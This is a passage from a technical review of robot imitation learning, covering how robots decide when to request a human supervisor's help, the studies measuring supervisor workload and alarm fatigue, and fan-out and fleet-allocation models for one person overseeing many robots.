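These targets exist only where the supervisor had control. To cover other situations, another term pulls the value at each recorded step towards 0.99 times the highest value at the next step. A value of +1 becomes 0.99 one step earlier and about 0.90 ten steps earlier, so the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. In a driving test, removing this term lowered the trained policy's success rate from 82% to 57%.

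The robot asks for help when the value of its planned action exceeds a threshold. The software sets the threshold so that 5% of the situations in the robot's own record lie above it. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's planned action and the supervisor's action differ by no more than ε.

Cai and colleagues say requests fade because, as the robot's actions come to match the supervisor's, fewer situations receive the +1 target and the values fall towards −1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the software keeps recalculating the threshold from the same values. If they all fell together, the threshold would fall too, and 5% of situations would still lie above it. Requests can fade only if the robot's new situations score lower than the old ones in its record. This seems to happen. On a simple test road, the robot asked for help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock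 after 2,000 training steps, and nowhere after 4,000. With ThriftyDAgger, it was still asking at both places.

The main tests were a driving simulator with heavy traffic and a grid world in which the robot had to find its way through a series of doors. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of an expert's attention.

| Method | Driving: success | Driving: expert's actions | Grid world: success | Grid world: expert's actions |
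|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 61% | 900 | 20% | 200 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| Demonstrations only | 33% | 2,000 | 1% | 2,000 |

HG-DAgger has fewer expert actions because the expert's watching also counted towards its 2,000 steps.

Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". In the driving test, this seems to mean a success rate about 40% higher with nearly the same number of expert actions, rather than 40% less work. In the grid world, expert actions did fall, from 2,000 to 400.

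The experts in these experiments were trained neural networks, not people. Even in the two opening attempts, they stepped in whenever their action differed enough from the robot's, so AIM learned to copy an intervention rule that already had the form its training targets assume. The Q-OIL experiments suggest that people follow a different rule, since they reacted more to lost progress than to single bad actions. AIM may still work with human supervisors, but these results are not evidence that it can learn when they would step in.

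### Choosing the rate of false alarms

Conformal prediction calculates a threshold from held-out data, meaning recordings that the software did not use for training. Suppose a robot has a score that rises when something looks wrong, and the user will accept a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. The user records 99 successful attempts and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful attempt is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, for *n* recordings and a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

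The calculation works with any score, but its guarantee limits unnecessary requests and not missed ones. Even a score of pure random noise would give false alarms in only 5% of successful attempts, but it would also catch only 5% of failures. The guarantee also requires new attempts to come from the same source as the recordings, which isn't the case in intervention-based training because each round changes the policy.

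Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) encountered the second problem in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. Their method, CRSAIL, measures novelty as the distance from the robot's situation to the fifth-nearest situation in the expert's data. The software calculates a threshold from the distances measured during the first policy's attempts. After that, the robot completes each attempt without anyone having to take over, and the expert then labels only the situations whose distance exceeded the threshold.

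The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly hold, because the policy changes and successive moments in an attempt resemble each other. They set α between 0.93 and 0.95, so the expert should nominally have labelled about 94% of situations. But in three simulated tasks, the expert labelled only 3% to 37% as many as in DAgger, where the expert labels every situation. The expert's data kept growing, so the distances shrank while the threshold stayed fixed.

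Firouzkouhi and colleagues deliberately kept the threshold fixed. When the software recalculates the threshold from the robot's current situations, a constant share of those situations counts as novel, so requests for help don't become less frequent. ThriftyDAgger's budget has the same effect because the software resets its thresholds after each attempt.

To balance a double pendulum, CRSAIL needed about a third as many labels as the earlier method that needed the fewest. It needed about half as many to push an object with a simulated arm, but a third more for a hopping robot. The experts were again trained programs, so the study did not measure human time. A person would have to label situations afterward, which the students in Laskey and colleagues' study did poorly.

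### Comparing the robot with its demonstrations

*AutoIntervene* applies a similar comparison to real robots with cameras. It stores the images from every moment of the training recordings, along with the actions that followed. While the policy is in control, the software finds stored moments that resemble the current view from all three cameras, then picks the three whose actions are closest to the policy's planned action. This gives two scores, one for how familiar the scene looks and one for how far the planned movement is from what worked before.

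The same view can recur at different stages of a task. An empty gripper above a box might be about to pick something up or have just put something down. So the software searches only a short stretch of each matching recording, and this stretch can move forward but never back. If the robot keeps missing a grasp, the search eventually reaches the end of the recording, which also triggers a request for help. In a test with repeated failed grasps, the robot asked for help in all 10 attempts, compared with three of 10 when the stretch stayed in place.

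The thresholds come from six demonstrations that the policy never trained on. The robot asks for help if the scene looks less familiar than in 95% of the moments in those demonstrations, or if its plan deviates more than in 95% of them. To regain control, its scores must be better than the worst 30% on both measures. Two checks in a row must agree, so a brief fluctuation does not switch control. After each round of training, the software recalculates the thresholds on the same six demonstrations. Because these show good behaviour rather than the robot's current behaviour, the robot can ask for help less often as it improves.

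*AutoIntervene* uses the language of calibration, but its 5% figure is not a conformal guarantee. The figure applies to single moments, and an attempt contains many. With only six recorded attempts, the lowest false-alarm rate per attempt that the conformal argument could guarantee is one in seven.

The main experiment covered seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel and packing it into a box. One group of policies learned from interventions that a person started and ended, and another from interventions that the software started and ended. The table shows averages after two rounds, with 25 unaided trials per task.

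| Training data | Success | Extra time in control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | 31% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56% | 466 seconds |
| Interventions timed by a person | 69% | 180 seconds |
| Interventions timed by the software | 80% | 123 seconds |

The software saved the operator about a minute of steering per task and still produced better policies. *AutoIntervene* attributes this to people handing back control late, so that their corrections end with steps the policy could already do. That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it separately. The larger potential saving is in time spent watching, which the experiment did not record.

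In a separate test of missed requests, someone moved the box 5 cm so that the policy's grasp would fail. The robot asked for help in time in all 10 of these attempts and did not ask in any of 10 normal ones. With LazyDAgger's rule, it asked in four of the 10 attempts with the moved box, and asked needlessly in eight of the normal ones. The difference is clear, but a rule that misses 10 or 20% of such failures would still fairly often catch all 10, and the test covered only one kind of disturbance.

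### Predicting failure from inside a VLA

Large pretrained models offer another source of signals, because the software can read the network's internal computations as it chooses an action. Some VLAs produce actions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces words, and assign a probability to each possible token. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, calculated four measures of uncertainty for every token and trained a small network to decide from them whether the robot needed help.

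They compared two ways of training this network. In one, a person marked every step of the recordings as needing help or not. In the other, the network learned only whether each whole attempt had succeeded. With step-by-step labels, it requested help in 47% of the steps in failing attempts and 5% of those in successful ones. With whole-attempt labels, the figures were 11% and 1%. A single conformal threshold on uncertainty gave 12% and 3%. Step-by-step labels produced many more requests where they were needed, but someone had to judge every step, which uses up some of the attention that the requests are supposed to save.

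A single threshold may do badly partly because uncertainty rises only briefly. According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), uncertainty can stay low through most of a failing attempt, with a short spike near the start of the failure. Averaging over the attempt hides the spike, so the paper's method uses the highest value in a sliding window.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the VLA's internal representation of the images and instruction. A small network, called a probe, turns the sequence of these representations into a failure score. Podolinsky and colleagues trained the probe only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure began, reasoning that later moments would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened. An AI model marked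 the start of each failure from video for about one cent per failed attempt, which removes most of the labelling work.

Their calibration also addresses the main gap in conformal prediction. The user chooses both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch before they begin. The software tests many thresholds on held-out attempts and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none does, it returns no threshold, which happened in four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. When it returned a threshold, both targets held in every case on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal method.

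The probe is still weak on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues score early detection out of 100, where random alarms would score roughly 20 or less. On a real robot, the probe scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on an unseen task. They demonstrated automatic corrections but did not measure whether these saved human time.

Their analysis also shows how to work out how many requests are genuine. If a share π of attempts would fail, and the alarm catches a share β of those and sounds falsely in a share α of the others, then the share of genuine alarms is

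πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose an alarm catches 60% of failures and sounds in 10% of successful attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, it would behave as follows.

| Attempts that would fail | Genuine requests | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

A fixed rate of false alarms therefore becomes harder to justify as the robot improves. Late in training, nearly every call would be unnecessary, and a supervisor might reasonably start to ignore them. Lowering the rate would help, but the robot would then miss more of the few failures that remain.

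### Asking at the right moment

Even an accurate request can come at an unhelpful time. An early takeover mostly records things the policy already does well, and a late one may omit the movement the policy needed to learn.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of a takeover affects training, using a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and move an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. An expert program took over at one of six fixed steps, and each policy trained on the same number of expert actions. After training, policies succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over at the start, and 78% if it had taken over at step 80.

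Their own rule monitors the features that a VLA's vision-language part passes to its action-generating part. It finds the main patterns of variation in these features across successful demonstrations. The score measures how much of the current features those patterns cannot reconstruct. The first threshold comes from the highest scores in held-out successful attempts.

The rule then adjusts its threshold after each takeover:

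- If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request was late, and the threshold goes down.
- If the policy would have done nearly the same as the expert at first, the request was early, and the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

If the robot fails without asking, there is no takeover to learn from, so the threshold does not change. The rule can therefore correct late requests but not missed ones, which is a serious weakness if the initial threshold is too high.

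Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks with up to three VLAs, for 15 combinations in total. After training, policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 52% for Diff-DAgger and 49% for full demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. Human-gated training reached 47%, but this comparison is unfair to human supervisors, because their stand-in took over only after a failure. The method's score was also better than its rivals at ranking failing attempts above successful ones in 13 of the 15 combinations. CRSAIL's much simpler distance measure did best in the other two.

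Zhao and colleagues again report the highest success rate for their method on a real robot that had to plug in a cable at two unfamiliar positions. The results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They matched the number of expert actions across methods but did not time the experts, and they did not report how many failures occurred without a request for help.

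Li and colleagues proposed Reward-DAgger, a simple rule that triggers requests for help with some delay. A general model trained on robot video uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help if this estimate falls sharply over the last 75 steps or has no upward trend over the last 225. The rule resembles the way people reacted to lost progress in the Q-OIL experiments. It does not depend on the policy, so it needs no recalibration when the policy changes.

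In four simulated tasks, the best settings had an average accuracy of at least 0.96 across failing and successful attempts, weighted equally, so they missed at most 8% of failures. Li and colleagues then chose one setting in simulation and used it unchanged for four tasks on a real arm. The policy succeeded in 39 of 80 trials at first and 51 after two rounds of corrections, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger and 42 for ThriftyDAgger. They also report a good return on human effort, but they measured effort by the number of attempts in which the robot asked for help, not by the time people spent helping.

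The disadvantage is that the robot asks for help only after it gets into trouble. It may fumble a grasp for several seconds before it detects the lack of progress. Li and colleagues therefore advise against using the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### Choosing moments after the attempt

A robot in simulation does not need to ask for help during an attempt. *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy run unattended and calls on the supervisor only after the policy has failed. The software runs the policy's network ten times for each moment with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The more the ten planned movements vary, the less certain the policy is.

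The software picks the three most uncertain moments of the failed attempt and shows a two-second clip around each. The supervisor, wearing a virtual-reality headset, selects the clip that most needs correcting, takes control of the simulated hand from that point and finishes the task. For comparison, another group of policies learned from corrections made after the supervisor watched the whole failed attempt and chose the moment unaided.

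The table shows the average time per correction, and the success of the policies from difficult starting positions after 50 demonstrations and 100 corrections.

| Task | Time: whole attempt | Time: clips | Success: whole attempt | Success: clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pan on a burner | 20.5 s | 12.5 s | 34% | 36% |
| Open a drawer | 17.4 s | 9.7 s | 92% | 86% |
| Turn a valve | 19.0 s | 10.1 s | 98% | 92% |

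Clips saved about eight seconds per correction (a little over 40%), or nearly 14 minutes over 100 corrections. The saving could be larger for long tasks, since these attempts lasted no more than eight seconds and left little to skip. Few other measurements in this area include the time a person spends deciding where to help.

The lower scores for the drawer and the valve suggest that the clips leave something out. The simulator reports every failed attempt, but all three clips can miss the moment that caused the failure, particularly if the policy was confident and wrong. Zurbrügg and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, where the software can restore the scene to the chosen moment. With a real robot, someone would first have to put every object back where it was.

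## Do robots that ask for help lighten the supervisor's load?

Researchers have tested most rules for requesting help by using a program as the supervisor, and interruptions don't tire or distract a program. Only a few studies have had people supervise robots both with and without help requests. The most direct comparison is still the user study that Hoque and colleagues ran with ThriftyDAgger in 2021.

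### Three robots and a card game

Ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics, each supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings onto cylinders. They tried four methods in random order. With ThriftyDAgger, LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a chime sounded, then switched screens and steered the robot that had asked for help until it no longer needed them. If several robots asked, the robots waited in a queue. When the queue was empty, the screen went black and the participant returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, participants watched videos of all three robots instead of playing the game, and took over when they saw fit.

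Each method ran for 350 steps, which took 10 to 13 minutes. The table shows averages per person.

| Method | Rings threaded | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs | Time steering | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 365 s | 626 s |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | 533 s | 793 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 415 s | 610 s |
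| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 448 s | 613 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots threaded 80% more rings than under human gating (HG-DAgger), even though participants were also playing cards. Divided attention probably explains much of the difference. With HG-DAgger, participants spent 57% of the steps steering one robot, when they could hardly watch the other two. A robot that got into trouble during that time kept going, whereas a ThriftyDAgger robot could stop and wait for help.

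Robots that ask for help are no advantage if they ask too often. SafeDAgger interrupted people twice as often as they stepped in under human gating, where they chose when to intervene, and its robots threaded the fewest rings. Participants felt it kept asking for help in very similar situations. LazyDAgger threaded about as many rings as human gating and needed slightly more human actions, so its one clear benefit was that it left people more time for the card game.

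That spare time accounts for most of the difference in card scores. Participants had about 260 seconds away from the controls with ThriftyDAgger and found a pair every 7.9 seconds. With SafeDAgger they had about 165 seconds and found a pair every 9.3 seconds. Their pace was the same with LazyDAgger, which interrupted them fewer than half as many times as SafeDAgger, so the study offers little evidence that the number of interruptions itself slowed people down.

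Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They gave all their ratings at the end, from memory.

The study was small, and ten minutes per method is too short to test fatigue, even though reducing fatigue is one of the main reasons to have robots ask for help. The simulation waited for each keypress, so a person could take half a minute to work out what was going on without hurting the robots' performance. No one played cards under human gating, so the two schemes had no second task in common.

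### The same second task with and without alerts

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In every session they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected. They could help the robot by placing a waypoint for it to go to.

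In one session, participants had to notice trouble for themselves. In another, an alert appeared if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a trained network decided when to alert them. It was trained on data from 134 simulated missions, with a reward for covering new ground and a penalty for alerts that achieved nothing. The network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. These predictions address a weakness of risk estimates, which can trigger a request when nobody can help.

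| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The learned rule did significantly better than both alternatives on area explored and workload. The fixed thresholds added only 5% to the area explored, which is small compared with the differences between participants. Participants said alerts were most useful while they were busy with the photographs, as a reminder to look back at the robot. But they rated the two kinds of alert almost equally useful and trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions.

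This is fairly good evidence that alerts lighten the load of someone who is also watching. It is weaker evidence for replacing watching with alerts, because participants could see the robot's map throughout. Jiang and colleagues also give no score for the photograph checking, so some of the gain could have come from doing that task less well. The robot did not learn from the help, so the study provides no evidence about training.

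*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a study of robots clearing rubbish, with 25 minutes per condition. Everyone used full remote control first, then a system that called on them when needed, then full autonomy. Practice and tiredness both build up over sessions this long, and because the order was fixed, their effects cannot be separated from the effect of the system.

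### What a request costs

When a robot asks for help, the supervisor has to stop doing something else. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a nursing robot assigned each failure to one of two people, and that person had to pause their main task to deal with it. The study measured the time from the notification until the problem was solved, which leaves out the time people need to pick up their own work again.

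Even without that, answering requests takes time. In the exploration study, 17 alerts at 14 seconds each come to about four minutes of a ten-minute session, and the learned rule's alerts come to about two minutes. These totals include the time the robot took to start moving again, so the person spent somewhat less. But these were easy requests, which a person could answer by clicking on a map.

A supervisor who arrives from another task also has to work out what the robot just tried, which someone who had been watching would already know. According to *Attune* (2026), the way a robot presents its behaviour affects a remote operator's awareness of the situation, and poor interfaces increase workload and misdirect attention. A chime and a live picture are therefore probably not enough. A replay of the last few seconds, like the clips in VR-DAgger, would give the supervisor much more information.

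Taking control of a dexterous robot is a physical problem too. The operator wears motion-capture gloves, and the robot's fingers normally copy the pose of the operator's fingers. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand rests open, the robot's hand springs open at takeover. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Their method, HandITL, copies only the changes in the operator's finger positions since the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still until the operator's hand moves.

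Two operators compared HandITL with ordinary switching by taking control of a robot that held either a drill or a small bread clip, 30 times per object with each method. With ordinary switching, the robot often dropped the object or released the drill's trigger. With HandITL, it kept its grip in nearly every case, and the jump in the hand's commanded position shrank by 99.8% for the bread clip and about 99% for the drill. Once in control, operators using HandITL were also faster at picking up and placing small parts (42.8 seconds against 52.9), with one failed grasp rather than eight in ten trials. They were slightly worse at pressing the drill's trigger, succeeding in eight of ten trials rather than all ten, because the robot's fingers no longer matched their own exactly and they couldn't feel the button.

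*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* keeps ordinary copying and deals with the mismatch before and during the takeover by using the five-second rewind, the pose display and the two-second blend. These steps protect the grip and are also meant to keep the clumsy adaptation stage that *ROVE* penalises out of the training data.

Rewinding works only if the objects can also return to their earlier positions. One of the project's five tasks was to rotate a marker within the robot's hand. Moving the fingers back does not move the marker back, so the team collected no corrections for that task.

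The corrections were also slow to collect. The team estimates 3.9 hours of work per 100 corrections, including watching and resets, compared with 2.0 hours per 100 demonstrations. The time was well spent on at least one task, where the first 50 corrections, or about two hours of work, raised the robot's success rate at passing the marker between hands from 10% to 65%.

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids a complete handover. Whenever the person intervenes, the robot carries out a mixture of the person's action and the policy's. The person's share grows when the two actions disagree, when the policy is in unfamiliar territory and when the person pushes the controller harder. Fourteen people with little robotics experience tried both BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger on a real arm in a single two-hour session. With blending, they completed successful attempts faster and intervened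 for fewer steps, but the results were inconclusive on whether their workload differed.

Blended corrections from trained operators also produced better policies. After five rounds, the robot put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. Blending makes each intervention easier to carry out, but the person still has to watch and decide when to intervene.

### False alarms and silent failures

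Alarm fatigue sets in when so many alerts are useless that people answer them late or not at all. A sensitive alarm can therefore be less useful than one that sounds less often. In the exploration study, for example, the fixed thresholds produced roughly 8 useful alerts and 9 useless ones in a ten-minute session, while the learned rule produced 6.7 useful and 4 useless.

If the supervisor answers every alert, the thresholds bring slightly more useful help than the learned rule. But if nine wasted responses in ten minutes lead the supervisor to skip one alert in four, without knowing which ones matter, the useful responses fall from 8 to 6, which is fewer than with the learned rule. The thresholds lose their advantage when the supervisor answers fewer than about 84% of their alerts.

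The study does not show whether anyone skipped alerts for this reason, and ten minutes is a short time in which to lose patience. An alert counted as useful only if the person intervened and the robot then made progress, so some of the "useless" alerts may have been justified but ignored or handled badly by the person.

A false alarm at least reaches someone, whereas a robot's failure can pass unnoticed if it doesn't ask for help and nobody is watching. The ThriftyDAgger training runs give an idea of how often this might happen. Across the ring, block-stacking and cable tasks, only one of 228 attempts failed when an expert watched a single robot throughout. With ThriftyDAgger, 21 of 227 attempts failed although an expert was on call. With LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues ran only on the two simulated tasks, nearly half of the attempts failed.

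Not all of these were missed requests. In some cases the robot may have asked and then run out of time, or taken back control too early. The watching expert also worked in unusually good conditions, supervising one robot in paused simulations without a long shift. A tired supervisor would miss more, but would have to miss a great deal to do as badly as LazyDAgger's rule.

A single rule can miss situations that need a human and also request help unnecessarily. Cai and colleagues compare two simulated drives in which software requests help when an ensemble's proposals vary too much. The software stayed silent when the car ahead suddenly turned right, and asked for help on a curve that a more proficient policy could manage by itself. A lower threshold might trigger a request when the car turns, but it would also add needless requests on the curve.

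Reviewing a random sample of recordings would help to expose missed requests. If the robot failed without asking for help in 20 of 1,000 unwatched attempts, a reviewer who checked 100 of those attempts at random would expect to find two failures. That would be enough to raise suspicion but too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

### Combining the schemes

The two schemes miss different problems, which is a good reason to combine them. In the earlier tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, an alert after ten seconds with no new ground covered would probably have caught the repeated passage that most people overlooked. People, however, can foresee trouble before any measure of progress falls.

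Supervisors seem open to combining help the robot requests with help they offer unasked. Of the 27 participants in the tunnel study, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. More experienced participants were more likely to step in unasked as well, and the researchers argue for supporting both. However, experience had no statistically significant effect on how people wanted help to begin, so designing separate interfaces for novices and experts would be premature.

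Another option is to have the supervisor watch at first and then let the robot ask for help, as Cai and colleagues' AIM does after one or two attempts. This order would probably suit human supervisors too, because they watch most reliably early on, when failures are frequent, and because the software still has few examples from which to learn when to ask. Going from two watched attempts to none seems abrupt for a real robot, so a team could keep watching until the software's requests had matched the supervisor's takeovers for a while.

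### When each scheme is the better choice

Suppose each attempt at the ring task lasts a minute. Watching 100 attempts takes 100 minutes, and in the experiment no watched attempt failed. ThriftyDAgger's supervisor was in control for 42% of the steps, or about 42 minutes, but about 12 attempts in 100 failed. Robot gating therefore saves about 58 minutes but adds about 12 failures, so by this rough calculation it is worthwhile if each failure takes up less than about five minutes of someone's time.

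The robot asked for help about once per attempt, so if each handover takes an extra 15 seconds of the supervisor's time, handovers use up 24 of the 58 minutes saved. The supervisor then saves time overall only if each failure takes less than about three minutes to fix. Putting a ring back on the table takes a few seconds, but replacing a broken gripper takes much longer, and the attention saved would not justify 12 broken grippers.

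Human gating is therefore the better choice for a single robot in short sessions, particularly early in training or when mistakes happen quickly and have serious consequences. It also suits tasks where the robot cannot safely stop and wait, such as driving in traffic. Robot gating is better when one person has several robots or other work to do, the robot can pause without making things worse, and a failure requires little more than a reset. It also needs a rule for when to ask for help that has been shown to work on the task, because three robots did worse with SafeDAgger's rule than when one person tried to watch them all.

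## Which robot should a supervisor help first?

When one person supervises several robots, two will sometimes need help at once, and the person or the software has to choose which to help first. How often this happens depends on how many robots each person has. Researchers have had a formula for estimating how many robots one person can supervise since the early 2000s.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

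fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone + time it takes to help it) / time it takes to help it

Fan-out, the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is the time a robot runs alone divided by the time it takes to help it, plus one. If a robot runs for ten minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the fan-out is 10 / 1 + 1 = 11. The supervisor helps eleven robots in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

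The "plus one" is the robot getting help. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot usually stands still while someone sets it up. If robots stand still while being helped, at most ten of the eleven are working at any moment.

Robots don't need help in a fixed order, so nobody can follow this schedule exactly. The standard model for random requests from a fixed number of machines is the finite-source queue. In its simplest form, running times and helping times are exponentially distributed, so a robot that has just been helped is as likely to need help in the next minute as one that has been running for an hour. A robot that needs help while the supervisor is busy stops and waits.

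With ten robots, the chance that exactly n of them are standing still is proportional to

10! / (10 − n)! × 0.1ⁿ

where 0.1 is the helping time divided by the running time. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.72, and all eleven terms add up to 4.66. So every robot is working for 1 / 4.66, or 21%, of the time, and the supervisor is busy for the other 79%.

The supervisor answers about 0.785 requests a minute. Each robot makes one request per ten minutes of work, so on average 7.85 robots must be working. Of the other 2.15 (about a fifth of the fleet), 0.79 are getting help and 1.36 are waiting. The average wait is therefore 1.36 divided by 0.785, or 1.7 minutes.

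The same calculation works for other numbers of robots.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Robots working | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 79% | 7.9 | 1.7 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 8.4 | 2.1 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 9.6 | 4.6 minutes |
| 20 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 minutes |

Going from 10 robots to 20 adds only about two working robots and removes nearly all of the supervisor's pauses, which is likely to cause active fatigue. Sharing robots between supervisors is better. If two people look after 20 robots together, instead of ten each, the average wait falls from 1.7 minutes to 1.1, because whoever is free can help any robot.

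### What people manage in practice runs

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out, the average number of robots making progress at any moment, by having groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes with 18 robots each. They offered prizes because earlier volunteers, who were paid just for taking part, had not tried very hard.

| Robot's behaviour at an obstacle | Fan-out, crowded maze | Fan-out, more open maze |
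|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Olsen and Wood could not time the interactions directly, because much of the supervisor's work is mental. Instead, they calculated "interaction effort" by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. All three kinds of robot had the same controls, so a correct formula should have given the same effort for each. In the crowded maze, the values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised interaction effort by 25 to 46%.

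The formula still tends to overestimate fan-out. At first, Olsen and Wood measured how long a robot could run by itself and used that as the time it could be left alone. This was too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get past an obstacle. The effort per interaction also seems to grow with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, the slowest had a fan-out of 4.4 and an effort of 3.5, and the fastest had a fan-out of 1.6 and an effort of 2.5. They suspect that people with more active robots spend more time choosing between them and remembering what each one was doing.

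Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, identify two kinds of waiting that the plain formula also omits. A robot may wait in the queue or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Requests from the robot should shorten the second wait, but they can add false alarms. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that fan-out ignores these. If every genuine request in the example came with a false alarm that took half a minute to dismiss, fan-out would fall from 11 to 7.7.

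### Assigning people to a fleet that learns

Fan-out treats the robots' abilities as fixed. In training, the robot that gets help also supplies the new data, so the choice of robot affects how soon the whole fleet needs less help. *Fleet-DAgger*, the 2022 paper by Hoque and colleagues that introduced return on human effort, was the first to formalize this problem for several robots and several people, under the name interactive fleet learning.

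In their formulation, N robots run the same policy in separate places, and M people can help them. At every step, the software fills in a table with a row for each robot and a column for each person, entering 1 if the person is helping the robot and 0 if not. A robot can have at most one helper, and a person can help at most one robot. The best rule for filling in the table is the one that gives the highest return on human effort over the fleet's entire operation.

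Fleet-DAgger is a family of such rules, which differ only in how they calculate a priority score for each robot. At each step, the software does the following:

- It scores every robot. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
- It leaves people where they are if they are still resetting a robot, or have been steering one for less than a minimum time.
- It sends everyone else to the robots with the highest scores, which may mean staying put.
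- It adds the steering to the shared data and updates the policy.

The simulations used a minimum takeover time of five steps. The return on human effort was lower with a minimum of one step, because people handed back control too early. It was also lower with a minimum of 20 steps or more. Very long takeovers kept people away from other robots and produced data that resembled ordinary demonstrations.

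Hoque and colleagues' own scoring rule is C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It first prioritizes robots that have broken a constraint, such as not falling over, and need a hard reset. It then prioritizes robots whose uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, is above a threshold, and finally robots with a high risk of getting stuck, as estimated by a value function. For an initial period, however, the rule gives stuck robots a score of zero.

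This invented example has five robots and two people. The thresholds are 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, as in two of the three simulated tasks.

| Robot | Stuck | Uncertainty | Risk | Place in line at first | Place in line later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | – | – | None | 1 |
| B | No | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| C | No | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| D | No | 0.02 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| E | No | 0.03 | 0.30 | None | None |

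At first, the two people steer B and C while A lies idle. Later, one of them resets A and the other steers B.

Leaving A idle does little harm early in training. In one test, 100 simulated humanoids ran a policy that had learned only from demonstrations, and the ten supervisors only reset robots. Over 10,000 steps, the robots needed 11,925 resets, each taking five steps. The resets took about 60% of the supervisors' time, and no robot ever completed the task.

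### How well C.U.R. worked

The main tests used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, for 10,000 steps. Policies that had already learned the tasks stood in for human supervisors. The tasks were making a humanoid walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and moving a cube in a robot hand. C.U.R. completed more tasks than any of the alternatives, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high.

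Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with resets but no steering. The table shows how many tasks the fleet completed.

| Who got help during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck robots only (resets, no steering) | 0 | 33 | 70 |
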